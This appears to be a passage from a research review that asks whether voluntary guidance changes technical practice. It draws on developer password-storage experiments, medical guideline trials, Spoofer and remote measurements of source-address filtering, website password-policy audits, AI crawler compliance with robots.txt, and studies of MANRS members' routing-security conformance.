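Unlike a notice, a client who pays for the work can make the practice part of the order. A group led by researchers at the University of Bonn studied how this affects password storage. The accepted practice is to "hash and salt" passwords. A hash is a scrambled version of the password that is hard to reverse, and a salt is a random string that the program adds before hashing so that two people with the same password don't end up with the same hash. Thieves who copy a database of salted hashes still have to guess the passwords, whereas they can read any that the developer stored as plain text.

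Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) studied 20 computer science students in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, and Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) studied another student sample in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*. No student in either study stored passwords securely without an explicit prompt. When the researchers asked why, students commonly said they would have stored them securely for a company.

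In a 2019 field study, *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues hired freelance developers online for a similar task, which they presented as a real project. The freelancers, too, generally left security out unless the client mentioned it. In *Replication* (2020), Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues repeated the study but openly presented it as academic research, to find out whether the deception had affected the results.

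Danilova and colleagues presented counts for 43 freelancers. Of the 21 who received no security request, 5 (24%) submitted secure code. Of the 22 whom the client asked for secure storage, 15 (68%) did, a difference of 44 points. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 71 points, but even the low end is large compared with any effect in the trial of network operators.

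Everyone in both groups could have looked up how to store a password. The request changed the developers' understanding of what the client wanted and would judge them on. The title of the 2019 study, *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, reflects the attitude that security was an extra the client could order. Students said that they would protect passwords in a real job, yet people who believed they had a real job mostly didn't. Answers to vignettes in the ACM experiment and others like it may similarly overstate how well people would act in practice.

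Seven of the 22 freelancers who received the request still wrote insecure code. Ignorance probably explains some of these failures. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), which examined why developers stored passwords as they did, found that many stored them insecurely while believing that they were following best practice. In a survey, these developers would say that they followed best practice. The study also notes that software libraries typically offer secure storage as an option that the programmer has to switch on. A library that stored passwords securely by default would protect users even when the developer had neither read the advice nor received the request.

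The password experiments don't test a best practice document either. They test one way a document could affect practice, in which a client reads it and includes its advice in the specification. This requires a client who knows enough to ask. The task was also small and self-contained. A freelancer can add hashing in an afternoon, whereas a network operator may have to reconfigure dozens of routers and risk an outage.

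### Larger trials in medicine

Medical researchers have studied guidance for longer and with far larger samples. Two of their results show the limits of what the technical experiments could have found.

The ARRIVE guidelines list what scientists should report when they publish an experiment on animals, such as how they chose the number of animals and whether they assigned them to groups at random. Many journals endorsed the list, but papers still omitted much of the listed information. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a firmer approach at the journal *PLOS ONE*. For a randomly assigned half of 1,689 submitted manuscripts, the journal required the authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist and say where in the paper each item appeared. It made no such request for the other half.

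None of the accepted papers in either group complied with the whole checklist. The only clear improvement was in the share of papers that properly described how the animals were kept, which rose from 52% to 74%.

The checklist came too late to change the experiments, but the authors could still have revised their manuscripts, usually by adding a few sentences about work already done. For most items they didn't, even though they had just filled in a form about them. This is about as close as an experiment has come to deliberately producing symbolic compliance, in which people complete the paperwork but change little else. The authors need not have been cynical, since someone hurrying through a long form at the end of a submission may honestly believe that the paper covers everything. The trial didn't include anyone to compare the forms with the manuscripts, which is the obvious missing step.

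A similar request might work better in engineering if it came before the work began. An AI company that must fill in a risk checklist before training a model could at least act on the answers, whereas one that fills it in afterwards is in the same position as the researchers asked to complete the ARRIVE checklist.

*Printed educational materials* (Giguère, Zomahoun and colleagues, 2020) is a systematic review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It covers studies in which doctors and other health workers received guidelines, journal articles or leaflets and nothing else. Compared with no intervention, the materials typically improved practice by about 4 percentage points, and the middle half of the results fell between 1 and 9 points. If 50 in 100 patients were getting the recommended treatment beforehand, about 54 would get it afterwards.

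An effect of four percentage points is small but not trivial, since sending a document costs very little and a health service may treat millions of people. The technical experiments were far too small to detect such an effect reliably. A trial needs roughly 2,200 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 32% to 36%. Lone and colleagues had 345 operators in their control group, and McNamara and colleagues had 56 professionals in theirs. Neither null result contradicts the medical evidence, because both experiments could have missed an effect of the size that Giguère and colleagues found.

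The medical figure may not carry over to network operators. A doctor who reads that one drug works better than another can prescribe it at the next appointment, and that patient benefits. Doctors can also face legal claims if they depart too far from accepted practice. A network operator has to find time for a risky change that mainly helps strangers, and nobody will sue if the change isn't made. So 4 points looks optimistic for filtering, though it might be too low for guidance that helps the engineer who follows it, such as a simpler way to avoid a common bug.

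Doctors treat many patients, so if a leaflet changes one habit, the change appears many times in the data. Only a small number of companies develop frontier AI, and each releases a major model perhaps a few times a year. No trial of voluntary commitments among them could be large enough to detect a 4-point effect, so researchers will have to study those commitments with other methods.

### Where the experiments agree

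Supplying a text or notice did not produce a large change in practice in any of the experiments on technical workers. This held for abstract principles and detailed instructions, for students and experienced staff, and for messages from a university and from a trusted national body. The one large effect came when a client asked for the practice directly. Because the experiments used different tasks and participants, they don't prove that requests generally work better than documents. A much better test would give some developers a guideline, others a contractual requirement with the same wording, and the rest neither.

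The experiments support the prediction that reminders do little for people who already know what they ought to do. They give less support to the other half of the prediction, that guidance works where knowledge is missing. The engineers in the bias experiment were given a technique they lacked but mostly did not use it. Knowledge may be necessary, but someone also has to want the result enough to allow time for it.

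These trials are also all poorly suited to detecting a document's slow, indirect effects. The longest of the technical trials followed its participants for less than five months, but a document can take years to reach practice indirectly, and when it does, it reaches the control group too. Nearly a third of the operators who received no notice appeared to close their gap during the trial, and some of them may have been responding indirectly to BCP 38.

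## Direct measurement of networks and websites

Researchers can often learn what an organisation does by sending something to its computers and observing the result, without relying on anyone's memory or honesty. They can send packets to a network to see which ones its filters let through, or sign up for a website to see which passwords it accepts. Server logs also record each page that a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, fetches. These methods can cover thousands of organisations, whereas the experiments covered a few hundred people.

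### How Spoofer tests a network

The filter that BCP 38 recommends is one of the harder practices to test, because the forged packet has to start inside the network. An outsider who sends forged packets to a network learns only how that network handles incoming traffic. The Spoofer project, run by the research group CAIDA at the University of California, San Diego, solves this by having volunteers run a test from inside their networks. Luckie and colleagues describe the test.

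1. A volunteer installs the program, which then runs in the background. It tests each network about once a week, and also whenever the computer joins a new one.
2. The program contacts the project's server and receives a list of tests to run.
3. It sends packets with false sender addresses to receiving machines in several places. Some of the addresses belong to distant networks and others are close to the computer's own.
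4. The project checks which packets arrived. If the program's ordinary traffic arrives and the forged packets don't, something dropped them.
5. To find the filter, the program sends forged packets that expire after one router, then two, and so on. A router that discards an expired packet sends an error notice to the apparent sender, which is a machine the project controls. The notices stop where the filter begins.

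Most home routers let a household share one public address by replacing the sender address on every outgoing packet. This usually erases the forged address, so a test run from behind one reveals little about the internet provider's own filter. In the year to August 2019, 87% of the networks with tests over IPv4 (the older and more common addressing system) had at least one test from behind such a router. Tests run without such a router are fewer but easier to interpret.

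### Little change in twenty years

In that year, 25.2% of the tested IPv4 networks and 32.1% of those using IPv6, the newer addressing system, had at least one block of addresses from which forged packets could leave the network. Luckie and colleagues compared the IPv4 tests that involved no address-sharing router with similar tests from 2006, and concluded that filtering had not generally improved. Later figures come from the project's final report to its government funder, *Augment Spoofer Project to Improve Remediation Efforts (ASPIRE)* (Claffy and Luckie, 2020), and from the running totals on CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* page, from which the last row is calculated.

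| Period | Address blocks that let forged packets out | Networks with at least one such block |
|---|---|---|
| First week of May 2006 | 18.3% | 20.4% |
| Year to August 2019 | 14.9% | 30.5% |
| Year to August 2020 | 17.1% | 33.2% |
| Year to November 2026 | 15.3% | 26.0% |

The share of leaky blocks has hardly changed. The share of leaky networks appears to have risen and then fallen, but this figure depends on how thoroughly volunteers test. If a network filters nine of its ten blocks, testing one at random has a 10% chance of finding the gap, while testing all ten is certain to find it. The 2006 figure comes from about a thousand tests in one week, after the technology site Slashdot encouraged its readers to try the program, while the 2019 figure comes from a year of automatic testing. The percentage could therefore have risen without operators removing any filters.

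Luckie and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how long an address block had been in use and whether its operator filtered it. One might expect more filtering in newer networks, since a network set up in 2015 would probably have newer equipment, and staff who trained when BCP 38 was already standard advice.

These numbers fit the prediction that a practice which mainly benefits outsiders will stop spreading well before everyone adopts it, but BCP 38 may still have had an effect. Spoofer started in 2005, five years after the document appeared, so it would have missed any early rise in adoption. The internet has also grown a great deal since then, so a constant percentage means that many new operators installed the filter.

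Another of the project's results fits the prediction badly. A network can also filter *incoming* packets that falsely claim to come from inside it. This protects the network itself, so operators should be more willing to do it. Yet 67.0% of tested IPv4 networks had a gap in their incoming filters, far more than had one in their outgoing filters. Two decades of campaigning for BCP 38 may have made operators pay more attention to outgoing traffic, or incoming filters may take more work than they appear to. The measurements are compatible with either explanation.

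### The project's emails to operators

CAIDA also tried to get the gaps fixed by sending 1,877 private emails, by the end of 2018, to networks that had failed a test. It counted a gap as repaired when a later test from the same place found that forged packets no longer got out. Repairs did not increase after bursts of emails or slow down when the emails stopped, and Luckie and colleagues concluded that the emails had no measurable effect.

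In April 2018 the project began sending monthly reports to the public mailing lists of network operators, naming the networks in each region that had failed its tests. Repairs doubled, from 10.6 a month to 21.5. Part of that increase probably came from extra testing, which found more gaps to repair. In Brazil, the number of networks with a known gap rose from 67 in the year before the reports to 168 in the year after. The share that made a repair is a better measure, and it rose less, from 21% to 31% in Brazil and from 16% to 24% in the United States. Neither rise is statistically significant on its own, and Brazil's national internet organisation was running training courses on the subject at the time. The later randomised trial, which also found little or no benefit from notices, is stronger evidence.

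Private emails may have worked better when the gap endangered the recipient. Repairs to incoming filters fell to about one a month when the emails stopped. But the project observed only 87 such repairs in more than three years, and a burst of them in 2019 was unrelated to its emails.

The testing program may have helped more than the emails. Of the 587 repairs to outgoing filters, 35% came within a week of the first failed test, which suggests that operators were using the program to check their own work. Operators who weren't checking could take much longer. CAIDA's monthly report for the United States and Canada, *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025), lists a network, ACS-INTERNET, that first failed in September 2016 and was still failing nine years later. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists the same network among the repairs.

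### Are the volunteers typical?

People who install a program to test for forged traffic probably care more about security than most, and so may the operators of the networks they use. By August 2019, volunteers had tested about a tenth of the world's IPv4 networks. To address this problem, Luckie and colleagues used older tests to predict the results of new ones, and the predictions improved as data accumulated. This shows that the data describe the tested networks reasonably well, but it can't reveal much about networks without volunteers. In a more independent check in 2017, another team paid online workers to run the test from 784 networks, 342 of which the project had never measured, and found a similar failure rate.

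A newer method gives much worse results. *OSAVRoute* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested networks remotely, without volunteers. Like the researchers in the randomised trial, Wang and colleagues relied on misconfigured devices that pass a packet on without changing its sender address. Earlier versions of this method could detect only networks that failed to filter, because no response could mean either a working filter or no such device. Wang and colleagues also set the packets to expire at successive routers, as Spoofer does, to see how far each one travelled. In the spring of 2025 they scanned the whole IPv4 internet three times and classified 3,310 networks. In 84.2% of them, forged packets escaped from every point tested. The equivalent figure in CAIDA's data for the preceding year was about 20%.

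Where the two methods tested the same address blocks, their results matched in at least 99.4% of cases. Nearly all of these blocks had no filter, so the comparison is a weak check on whether OSAVRoute recognises filters. The difference in the methods' overall results must therefore come largely from which networks each one reaches, and 95% of the networks in the remote scan had no Spoofer result. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to Spoofer's reliance on volunteers. Members of MANRS, the voluntary routing security programme, made up 23.9% of the networks in Spoofer's data but only 4.3% of those in the remote scan. Spoofer also tests relatively more universities and hosting companies, which filter more often than internet providers do.

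But the remote method is probably biased in the opposite direction. It can test only networks where someone has misconfigured a device in a particular way, and careless operators are more likely both to make that mistake and to neglect filtering.

The most recent figures show how much the method matters. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines several methods. It is a draft that largely the same team submitted to the IETF, and it expired in September without becoming an IETF document. In January 2026, the team found no outgoing filtering in 85.8% of 2,648 IPv4 networks, compared with 12.9% of 481 IPv6 networks. The draft's explanation is that the remote methods don't work for outgoing IPv6 traffic, so the IPv6 figure comes entirely from programs that people install inside the network. This seems likelier than operators being so much more careful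 with IPv6, because in the 2019 Spoofer data, connections that filtered IPv6 also filtered IPv4 about 90% of the time.

After more than twenty years of measurement, researchers still can't say whether most networks follow BCP 38. The true share of networks with no filter probably lies between the volunteers' figure and the remote scan's, which is a very wide range. The trend is more reliable than the estimate for any one year. If Spoofer's volunteers have always been unusually careful, their results overstate filtering every year, but a large improvement should still have shown up.

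Wang and colleagues also found a nationwide internet provider that had tried to filter forged packets but failed in places. The provider told them that it filtered traffic at every boundary between its city networks and its backbone, but forged packets escaped from 78 of the 754 addresses they tested. In most of the affected blocks, engineers had listed the permitted addresses and assumed that the router would reject all others, but it allowed them by default. The provider corrected the error once it saw the evidence.

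### Password rules

Password rules are a useful contrast to filtering because a website that follows good advice protects its own users, and some of the advice is to do less.

For years websites required a mixture of capitals, digits and symbols, and people responded with predictable passwords like "P@ssw0rd1". In June 2017, NIST revised its digital identity guidelines, which bind US federal agencies but are voluntary for most companies. It told organisations to require at least eight characters, to reject passwords that are common or have appeared in known breaches, and to stop requiring particular types of character.

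Anyone can check a site's password rules by trying to open an account. In *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices*, Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan (2022) checked 120 of the most popular English-language websites by hand. They tried 40 very common or easily guessed passwords on each, and 71 sites accepted all 40. About 45% of sites still required particular types of character, five years after NIST had advised against it. Only 15 sites (13%) met all of the researchers' criteria, which came from research on passwords and closely resemble NIST's advice.

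Alroomi and Li (2023) automated the process in *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*. Their software found sign-up pages, submitted different passwords and inferred each site's rules from which ones it accepted. Across more than 20,000 sites, about three quarters allowed passwords shorter than eight characters, and only 28% blocked common passwords. The poor results were therefore not limited to the largest sites.

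Most sites had evidently not adopted all of the advice after five years. It is harder to tell how quickly the advice spread, because each study tested sites only once. A site with no rule about symbols in 2022 may have dropped the rule after reading NIST's guidelines, or may never have had one. To measure the lag, researchers would have to test the same sites every year and record when each one changed. NIST also changed its guidelines in 2025. It had previously advised against character rules, and it now prohibited them for organisations that claim to follow the guidelines. It also raised the minimum to 15 characters for passwords used without a second form of identification, so a site that had adopted the eight-character minimum for such passwords in 2024 was out of date a year later.

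The slow uptake is hard to explain if sites decide whether to follow guidance purely by what they gain from it. Deleting a rule requiring symbols in passwords takes little work and would please customers. Site owners may suffer little of the harm when an account is broken into. Or auditors and customers may still associate complicated rules with security, in which case a site might keep the old rule to preserve its legitimacy, as Meyer and Rowan would expect.

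### robots.txt and AI crawlers

A website's owner can post a text file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit which pages and how long they should wait between visits. The convention dates from 1994, and the IETF published it as a formal specification in 2022. The file doesn't physically block crawlers, so it works only if their operators choose to respect it, and an AI company that does so may have to do without pages it wants. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) notes that some legal scholars think ignoring the file could have legal consequences.

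Site owners have asked crawlers to observe many more restrictions since companies began collecting web pages to train chatbots. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of start-ups' robots.txt files, cites an audit of the websites that supplied widely used training datasets. The audit found that restrictions rose rapidly in 2023 and 2024, and that sites restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than other developers'.

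Whether crawlers comply with robots.txt seems to depend on who operates them. In an early test, seven AI crawlers visited the researchers' site. The six whose operators had promised to respect robots.txt did so. ByteDance had made no such promise, and its crawler, Bytespider, ignored the file. The result is encouraging for voluntary promises, but it rests on only seven crawlers.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) describe the test of seven crawlers in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* and report a far larger one of their own. They recorded visits to 36 websites at Duke University over about 40 days in early 2025 and identified 130 crawlers that declared their names. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The restrictions ranged from a request to wait between visits to a request to stay away altogether.

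Crawlers complied less as the requests in robots.txt became stricter, so the file was least reliable for site owners who most wanted to keep crawlers out. The most compliant crawlers belonged to companies that analyse how websites rank in search results. Crawlers that gather AI training data or fetch pages for AI assistants complied less. Conventional search engines were among the least compliant, so poor compliance was not unique to AI companies. Crawlers for AI search products rarely checked the file at all.

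Some of the compliance may have been accidental. A crawler that visits once an hour satisfies a request to wait 30 seconds whether or not it has read the file. A request to stay away is a much better test, because every crawler that would otherwise fetch the pages has to change its behaviour to comply. Compliance may therefore have fallen partly because the strict request exposed crawlers that had been ignoring the file all along.

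The three files also went up one after another, so anything else that changed during those weeks could affect the comparison. This matters because traffic was very uneven. Two crawlers, Apple's Applebot and the Chinese search engine crawler YisouSpider, made nearly a third of all visits, and YisouSpider was especially active in mid-March. An average for "AI search crawlers" or "search engines" may mostly reflect one company's crawling. Randomly assigning crawlers to different versions of the file over the same period would deal with the timing problem.

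Visitors are also difficult to identify. Crawlers identify themselves with a line of text that anyone can copy, and Kim and colleagues attributed some apparent violations to impostors using the names of respectable crawlers. This makes honest operators look less compliant than they are. A company could also hide its own violations by sending a crawler without a recognisable name. Only about 42% of recorded visits came from known crawlers, and the rest came from people or from software that the researchers couldn't identify.

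Compliance with newer requests will be harder to check. Cloudflare, an internet services company, has introduced an extra line for robots.txt that lets site owners say separately whether they accept the use of their pages for search, for answering questions with AI and for training models. A server log shows that a crawler fetched a page, but not what its operator did with the page afterwards.

### What measurement from outside misses

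The greatest weakness of these studies is that they record what an organisation does but not why. A filter that an engineer installed after reading BCP 38 looks the same from outside the network as one that was on by default in the router. Repeated measurements can rule out some explanations, since a practice that was already common before a document appeared can't owe much to it. But most measurement projects start only after people begin to worry about a problem, and by then the guidance may be years old.

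A passed test also shows only that filtering worked where and when the test was run. *Martians Among Us (2025)* looked for packets whose sender addresses should never appear on the public internet, and recorded which networks passed them along. Spoofer had recently rated about 63% of those networks as safe. Some of these were probably forwarding packets from other networks, which Spoofer does not test for, but others may have filtered only the part a volunteer tested. A failed test is more conclusive, because one escaped packet proves that there is a gap in the filtering.

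Researchers can't observe many practices from outside an organisation. They can find out whether a website accepts "12345678" as a password, but they can't see whether it hashes and salts that password or stores it as plain text unless thieves publish the database. They also can't see how a company responds to an attack. To study these practices, researchers depend on what organisations are willing to disclose. In 2012 an advisory group to the US communications regulator wrote a voluntary code for internet providers on dealing with networks of hijacked computers. The regulator asked the providers to state publicly whether they would follow it, but they refused. According to Luckie and colleagues, this made it impossible to assess whether the code worked.

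## Comparisons of those who joined with those who did not

Suppose that half the members of a voluntary programme follow some practice when it begins, and 60% do a few years later. Among non-members, the share goes from 15% to 25%. A researcher who arrives at the end finds members 35 points ahead and may credit the programme. But members were also 35 points ahead at the start, and both groups improved by the same amount:

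estimated effect of joining = members' change − non-members' change = (60 − 50) − (25 − 15) = 0

Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that members would have improved as fast as non-members if they hadn't joined, which may be wrong. If the members who found the practice easy had already adopted it, the rest might have produced a rise of only 4 points without joining, and the programme would have caused the other 6.

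The method also requires each group to contain the same organisations throughout. Suppose 5 of a programme's 10 members follow the practice, and then 10 more organisations join, all of which already follow it. The members' rate rises from 50% to 75%, although no organisation has changed its practices.

### What MANRS members promise

MANRS, the voluntary routing security programme, mostly concerns how networks tell each other where to send traffic. Each network announces the blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. The protocol they use, Border Gateway Protocol, doesn't check whether an announcement is true, so a network can announce someone else's addresses, by mistake or to steal the traffic. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Route Origin Validation (ROV) Deployment in the Real World*, cite a day in October 2021 when one network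 reportedly announced 3,786 blocks that conflicted with the announcements of 972 other networks.

Members promise to register and filter routes, which makes this harder. Registration means recording in a public database which network may announce each block. Filtering means checking customers' announcements against such records and refusing to pass on any that contradict them. Filtering works only if people have registered their routes, and registration achieves little without it.

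MANRS requires internet providers to register in one of two kinds of database, the Internet Routing Registry or the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), and recommends RPKI. The Internet Routing Registry dates from 1995, and some of its databases check entries only loosely. RPKI, introduced in 2012, uses cryptographic signatures to prove that the holder of the addresses made the record.

Du, Testart and colleagues (2022), in *Mind Your MANRS*, made the first independent study of whether members keep these promises. For each network, they calculated:

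registration conformance = properly registered blocks announced ÷ all blocks announced × 100%

A block counts as properly registered if it matches an RPKI record, or if the older registry names the right network for it. To pass, internet providers need at least 90% of the blocks they announce to be properly registered. Cloud providers and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, need 100%. A network that announces 20 blocks, 18 of them properly registered, would pass as an internet provider but fail as a cloud provider.

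To measure filtering, Du and colleagues calculated the share of customers' announcements that were badly registered but that a network still passed on. A network conformed fully only if that share was zero.

### How members compared with other networks

In May 2022, 810 of the 849 networks (95%) in the programme for internet providers met the registration standard, as did 18 of the 21 content and cloud networks. One large provider owned 24 of the 39 provider networks that failed. The three content and cloud networks that failed had registered more than 98% of their blocks.

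Du and colleagues found that over 83% of the 794 members conformed on filtering, but they counted as conforming the 359 members that passed on no customer announcements and so had nothing to filter. Of the other 435, 301 (69%) conformed.

None of the 24 largest MANRS members, each with more than 180 customer networks, fully conformed on filtering, though one bad announcement among thousands counts as a failure. Badly registered announcements made up only 2.5% of those passed on by the median large member and less than 15% for the worst, compared with 41.4% for the worst large non-member. Six months later, 2 of 27 large members conformed, according to APNIC's *Studying the conformance of MANRS members* (2023).

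These results show how many members kept their promises, but not whether members did better than other networks, so Du and colleagues also compared members with non-members of similar size. A small network has at most 2 customer networks, and a medium one has up to 180.

| Share of networks in May 2022 that | Small: members | Small: others | Medium: members | Medium: others | Large: members | Large: others |
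|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced only routes with valid RPKI records | 61.0% | 24.7% | 41.5% | 23.8% | 12.5% | 5.9% |
| Announced only routes valid in the older registry | 72.3% | 70.0% | 52.1% | 48.0% | not given | not given |
| Passed on no announcements that contradicted RPKI | 99.2% | 99.1% | 91.3% | 92.4% | 45.8% | 36.0% |

(The paper prints 60.1% for small members in the top row, but its own counts, 264 of 433, come to 61.0%.)

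Members were far ahead of non-members in RPKI registration but barely ahead in the older registry, and large members were behind there. The median large member had valid records in the older registry for 63.5% of its routes, compared with 84.0% for large non-members. Du and colleagues suspect that networks stop maintaining their old records when they move to RPKI. If so, a study of only the older registry would have made some of the more careful networks look negligent.

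The lead in RPKI is harder to credit to the promise itself, because members had promised only to register somewhere, and MANRS merely recommended RPKI. Of the address space that members announced, 97.6% met the registration requirement, against 87.2% for non-members, a gap of about 10 points. RPKI records covered 58.2% of members' address space and 30.2% of non-members', a gap of 28 points. The recommendation may have persuaded members to use RPKI, or networks that adopt RPKI early may also be more likely to join MANRS.

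Small and medium members filtered no better than non-members of similar size. The small networks provide little evidence, because they pass on few routes and rarely receive a bad one. The medium networks are a fairer test, and members there did about a point worse. Large members seemed to filter more, but there were only 24 of them, so the gap in the table could easily be due to chance.

Du and colleagues also looked at which networks bad announcements travelled through. About a third of the announcements that were valid or unregistered in RPKI tended to travel through members rather than non-members, compared with 14% of those that contradicted RPKI. This suggests that members as a group stop more bad routes, and the larger ones probably account for most of the difference. But researchers can't observe filtering directly. Once one network drops a bad announcement, every network further along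 the path appears to be filtering.

*Withdrawing the BGP Re-Routing Curtain (2018)*, an earlier comparison, also favoured MANRS members, who seemed to filter deliberately altered route announcements more tightly than non-members did. The researchers had picked out members as the networks that "intuitively should be most likely" to filter. That was sensible, but if people expect networks that join to be careful anyway, the difference is weak evidence that joining changed their filtering.

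### What members did before they joined

Du and colleagues plotted the RPKI coverage of members and non-members for each year from 2015 to 2022. Members' coverage grew faster in the later years, which at first seems to provide the evidence missing from the single-month comparison.

But the line for members covers a changing set of networks. MANRS opened a programme for content and cloud networks in 2020, and Du and colleagues attribute the steep rise after that year to its members, such as Amazon and Cloudflare, which registered more than 1,700 blocks. The chart can't show whether these companies registered their routes because they were joining or would have done so anyway. The same problem arose in the invented example, where the programme's rate rose to 75% when ten compliant organisations joined.

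At least one member changed little when it joined. The operator of a one-person network wrote in *Joining MANRS*, on bgp.rodeo, that the network had already been filtering and registering its routes for some time, and that joining was "mostly putting a public name on practices I already consider table stakes". One blog post can't show how common this is, but it illustrates a selection effect, in which networks that already follow the practices choose to join.

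The data that Du and colleagues collected would allow a better study. The Internet Society gave them each member's joining date, and they had monthly RPKI records going back to 2014. A researcher could follow each network for several years before and after it joined and compare it with similar networks that never did. The study would have to start well before the joining date because an operator may tidy up its records in order to apply. A comparison that started on the day of joining would count those improvements as existing practice and miss part of the programme's effect.

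Brazil might offer the most useful cases. Its national internet organisation, NIC.br, ran a campaign that brought roughly 90 small networks into MANRS in 2020. Those operators still chose to respond, but they may have been more typical than operators who sought out the programme on their own.

For now, the closest measure of change is a comparison of the May 2022 results with the update that APNIC published. Between May and November, RPKI coverage rose from 58.2% to 60.1% of members' address space, and from 35.2% to 38.8% of all address space. Members were still far ahead, but the internet as a whole improved faster, which shows that a group can have a large lead at one moment without improving faster than others. This isn't good evidence that MANRS has no effect, because six months is a short period and the membership changed during it.

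Non-members can also catch up by other means. In November 2022, members were ahead on RPKI coverage in every region except Asia and the Pacific, where many non-members served by the Japanese and Taiwanese address registries had registered their routes, possibly because of local campaigns. Madory (2024) reported in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* that RPKI records covered a majority of all IPv4 routes by May 2024. The 2022 figure of 24.7% for small non-members is therefore probably well out of date.

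### Forged traffic

MANRS also asks members to filter traffic with forged sender addresses, as BCP 38 recommends. Filtering is compulsory for content and cloud networks but optional for internet providers, which make up most of the membership. By August 2019, 159 of the 205 participating organisations had promised to filter anyway.

Luckie and colleagues checked these promises with the Spoofer program, separating tests run behind an address-sharing router from tests run without one. MANRS asks applicants for a test run without such a router, so members probably ran the tests of that kind themselves. Tests run behind a router more likely came from visitors or customers.

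In tests that networks probably ran on themselves, 11 of 99 member networks (11.1%) let forged packets out. In tests run by visitors, 25.0% of 108 member networks did, compared with 22.0% of networks in general. Luckie and colleagues concluded that networks that promise to filter are no more likely than others to do it properly.

With 108 networks, the members' true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 34%, so the result rules out a large advantage for members but not a modest one. The two kinds of test also reached different networks, so their results aren't strictly comparable. Still, one would expect this gap between the results if operators test the part of the network they have just fixed. This needn't involve bad faith, since a large network has many places to test and an applicant needs only one good result.

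Two later studies also found members with gaps. *The Closed Resolver Project (2020)* found that forged packets could escape from 81 of 515 member networks. According to *Martians Among Us*, 359 member networks in 2023 passed along packets whose sender addresses should never appear on the public internet. In May 2024, MANRS rated 235 of those networks as conforming on forged traffic, though some may have fixed the problem by then.

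The 359 networks were about 28% of the membership, whereas no more than about 10% of all networks passed such packets along. Members tend to be bigger, and a network that carries traffic for others has many more chances to be caught, so this gap does not show that MANRS makes networks careless. In the data that Du and colleagues used, about 44% of members were medium or large, compared with 6% of non-members. A comparison can make members look worse than they are if it ignores size, or better if it ignores their habits before joining.

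### Why members led on one practice and not another

The size of the members' lead depends on which practice one measures.

| Practice | Status for internet providers | Who benefits | How outsiders can check | Members' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route registration | Compulsory, in either database | Mainly whoever holds the addresses | Compare public records with announcements | Large in RPKI, small in the older registry |
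| Route filtering | Compulsory | Mainly other networks | Watch for bad announcements that get through | Some among large networks, none among small and medium ones |
| Filtering forged traffic | Optional | Mainly other networks | Usually test from inside the network | None found |

Registration is compulsory and protects the network's own addresses, and anyone can check it on any day. It also takes small networks little work, since three quarters of them announce no more than five address blocks. Filtering forged traffic has none of these advantages. This fits the predictions that practices which mainly benefit outsiders will stall and that organisations keep promises more often when others can check them. Because registration has all these advantages at once, the comparison can't show which matters most.

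Route filtering offers a little evidence on whether making a practice compulsory is enough to improve it, because filtering is compulsory for members but mostly benefits others. Medium-sized members don't filter routes noticeably better than medium-sized non-members, which suggests that compulsion alone is not enough.

Qin and colleagues asked network operators, not all of them MANRS members, why they didn't filter their customers' routes. Of the 82 who responded, 43.9% said they lacked the time and 23.2% said that some customers didn't want their announcements dropped. A MANRS member with such a customer has promised to refuse routes that the customer is paying it to carry. The researchers' simulations suggest that filtering the routes a network receives from its own providers would prevent more hijacks than the customer filtering that MANRS requires. Some operators that break the MANRS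 rule may therefore be doing something at least as useful if they filter their providers' routes instead.

The comparisons can't detect any influence that MANRS has on members and non-members alike, such as making filtering seem normal. Qin and colleagues tested one small part of this influence in a randomised trial. They emailed operators whose networks had passed on bad routes, and some of the emails mentioned that MANRS calls for filtering. Within 55 days, 13 of the 134 networks whose operators were sent that version appeared to start filtering, as did 11 of the 138 whose operators were sent no email. This result is compatible with anything from a sizeable reduction in the share that started filtering to more than a doubling, so it shows only that mentioning MANRS had no dramatic effect.

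### MANRS+ and testable promises

In 2022 the Internet Society sent each MANRS member a private monthly report and declined to publish individual members' failures. Du and colleagues contacted six large member organisations about badly registered routes and received five replies. Two respondents didn't know the monthly reports existed, and the other three wanted information that was easier to act on. Two organisations found the cause of their errors and corrected them, so for them a specific complaint seems to have worked better than the routine report.

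MANRS has since been developing a stricter tier, called MANRS+, for companies that sell internet connections to other businesses. A draft list of controls specifies whether the evidence for each should come from measurement, an audit or the provider's own declaration (MANRS, 2025). The evidence on forged traffic would include a Spoofer test from a customer's network and documentation of how the provider maintains its filters. A test from a customer's network is harder to stage than one from wherever the provider chooses. The organisers would check that a provider's contact address works by sending it an email and expecting a person to answer.

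Route filtering is harder to test, because existing measurements depend on a bad announcement turning up. A provider whose customers never make mistakes will look as if it filters, even if it has no filter at all. Bruder and Müller (2025), in *MANRS+*, describe a way to test the filter directly:

1. The tester sets up two small networks and connects both to the provider. One acts as a customer, and the other as a neighbour that should receive the provider's customer routes.
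2. The tester adjusts the public registration records so that a particular announcement ought to be refused, and waits for the change to spread, which can take an hour or even a day.
3. The pretend customer makes the announcement.
4. If it reaches the pretend neighbour, the provider has failed to filter it.
5. The tester withdraws the announcement within about two minutes, so that it doesn't spread far.

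The tester also sends an announcement that the provider should accept, since a provider that blocked everything would otherwise pass.

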